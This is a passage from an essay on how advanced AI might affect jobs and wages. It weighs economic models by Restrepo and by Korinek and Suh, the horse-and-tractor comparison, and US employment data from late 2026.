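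Restrepo concludes that workers as a group would earn more after AGI than in an economy with no computing power, where they receive all the income. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce as much as they did in that economy. This is compatible with the collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, where wages fall to exactly what people would earn with no machines at all. Today's workers earn much more than that because they already work with machines, so their wages could fall from today's level even if Restrepo is right.

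In Restrepo's model, AI also does scientific research. If computing power grows by 30 per cent a year and each 3 per cent of extra research effort eventually raises technology by 1 per cent, technology and wages grow by 10 per cent a year and output by 40 per cent. Workers become richer, but their share of output shrinks towards zero. Restrepo fixes the growth of computing power in advance, so economic growth does not explode. This assumption leaves out the feedback loop in which better AI helps to produce more chips.

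The transition is more painful if automation is limited by software rather than computing power. When computing power is plentiful, firms automate a task as soon as someone finds out how, and the wages of the people who did it can drop suddenly. Firms automate gradually if computing power is scarce, and total wages rise as they do. Rapid progress in software alone could therefore still lead to gradual automation if the new AI systems needed more chips than were available.

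### Why work might remain

Computing power is scarce now. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Ten such companies would have 200 million AI workers, far fewer than the about 3.6 billion human workers worldwide. Firms would use the AI workers where they were worth most and leave much of the other work to people.

The scarcity might not last long, though. The stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and training efficiency about 2.5-fold. If the efficiency of running models improved as fast as training efficiency, 200 million AI workers would become 3.6 billion in less than a year and a half. The AI workers would need robots to do physical work, and those would take longer to build.

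Cheaper work can also create more demand for it. If AI makes workers S times as productive and prices fall in proportion, the number of jobs changes by a factor of

S^(ε − 1)

where ε is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. Jobs increase if ε is above 1 and decrease if it is below 1. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work to begin with. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If AI made the coding ten times as fast, engineers would be 1.43 times as productive overall. There would be about 20 per cent more jobs if ε were 1.5, and 16 per cent fewer if it were 0.5.

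Employment in an occupation has sometimes grown and sometimes shrunk after machines took over part of the work. The economist James Bessen found that nineteenth-century machines removed 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth in America, yet the number of weavers grew because people bought so much more cloth. Narayanan gives the example of cash machines, which made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and still needed tellers. By Bessen's figures, the number of tellers in an average city branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004, while the number of city branches rose by 43 per cent, roughly cancelling out the fall. Since about 2010, however, the number of American tellers has fallen by roughly a third as customers have moved to online banking.

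More demand helps workers only if people still do part of the job. If AI could do all of a translator's work, cheaper translation would lead to far more translation but not to more translators. Narayanan expects people to keep an important part of the work, because effort will shift from building things to evaluating them, much as the crews of modern ships steer instead of rowing. AI research is already shifting this way, but that is weak evidence that people will keep an important part once AI systems can also evaluate well.

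People might also keep some jobs because customers want a person to do them. Chess programs have been stronger than the best human players since the mid-2000s, but people still prefer to watch humans play. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and suggest priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages rising even if machines could do everything. But they think people might stop insisting on human judges if AI judges were clearly fairer.

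Restrepo is more sceptical, and asks whether anyone would refuse an ill child the best available treatment because an AI system provided it. This argument is persuasive for medicine, where patients mainly want to get better, but less so for sport or religious services, where people are paying partly for a human to do the work. However, very few people make a living from chess, so it is unclear how much work of this kind there would be.

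### The comparison with horses

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that people would become less important in production just as horses had in farming, where tractors "first diminished and then eliminated" their role. The history of horses also shows how past trends can mislead forecasters. For decades machines increased the demand for horses, since railways needed them to carry goods to and from stations. The number of horses and mules in the United States rose from about 4 million in 1840 to more than 20 million in 1900. But once engines could do the remaining work, the number on American farms fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 3 million in 1960.

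The usual reply to the comparison between workers and horses is that people can learn new kinds of work and horses cannot. This holds as long as there is work that AI cannot do, but it fails if AI can learn new tasks just as well. Horses also had no claim on the profits from tractors, whereas people own property and vote, so a society in which machines did everything could tax the machines' owners or give everyone a share. That would protect people's incomes but would not protect their wages.

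Restrepo's argument about a zone without AI suggests another difference between workers and horses. Horses could not have kept their old place in a zone without tractors, because feeding them took about a quarter of American cropland, and farmers could earn more by growing food for people. Restrepo accepts that the argument can fail if workers have to compete with AI for a scarce resource. The comparison with horses is therefore most worrying if data centres and robots make land or energy too expensive for people who live on their wages, though landowners would gain.

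### Jobs in late 2026

So far there is no sign of mass unemployment. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026) gives an unemployment rate of 4.0 per cent, although hiring had stalled. Fortune reported the same month that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers usually lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people a month. Goldman also estimated that construction jobs tied to data centres were 319,000 above their earlier trend.

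Companies' explanations for layoffs are not very reliable. Narayanan says every company his team examined was under financial pressure and found it convenient to blame AI. But layoff counts miss people companies would have hired without AI. Goldman thinks AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry.

Young software engineers may already be losing out in this way. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, 2025) found from payroll records that the number of American software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20 per cent between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older developers held up. AI is a plausible cause, since beginners do more of the routine coding. But technology companies had also hired unusually many people in 2021 and cut back when interest rates rose.

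Narayanan reports that the number of translators has stayed roughly stable, although machine translation was close to human quality nearly a decade ago. This is evidence against the simplest predictions that machines will replace workers, but the case of the handloom weavers is a reason to look at pay as well. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 43 per cent of translators said that generative AI had reduced their income. People who have lost work are more likely to answer such a survey, so the true share may be lower.

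AI laboratories should be among the first employers to need fewer researchers if AI can replace them. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the laboratories' total staff doubled or tripled each year, but these estimates end in 2025, before AI led much of the laboratories' work. They also count all employees, so hiring in sales and customer support could keep the totals rising even if a company had stopped hiring researchers.

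None of this can yet show whether AI will follow the pattern of earlier automation. Most businesses still don't use AI, and nobody has fully automated AI research, so the conditions for a break with the past have not been met. Also, in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, wages rise for years before they collapse, so low unemployment and rising pay in 2026 would fit that scenario as well as they would fit business as usual.
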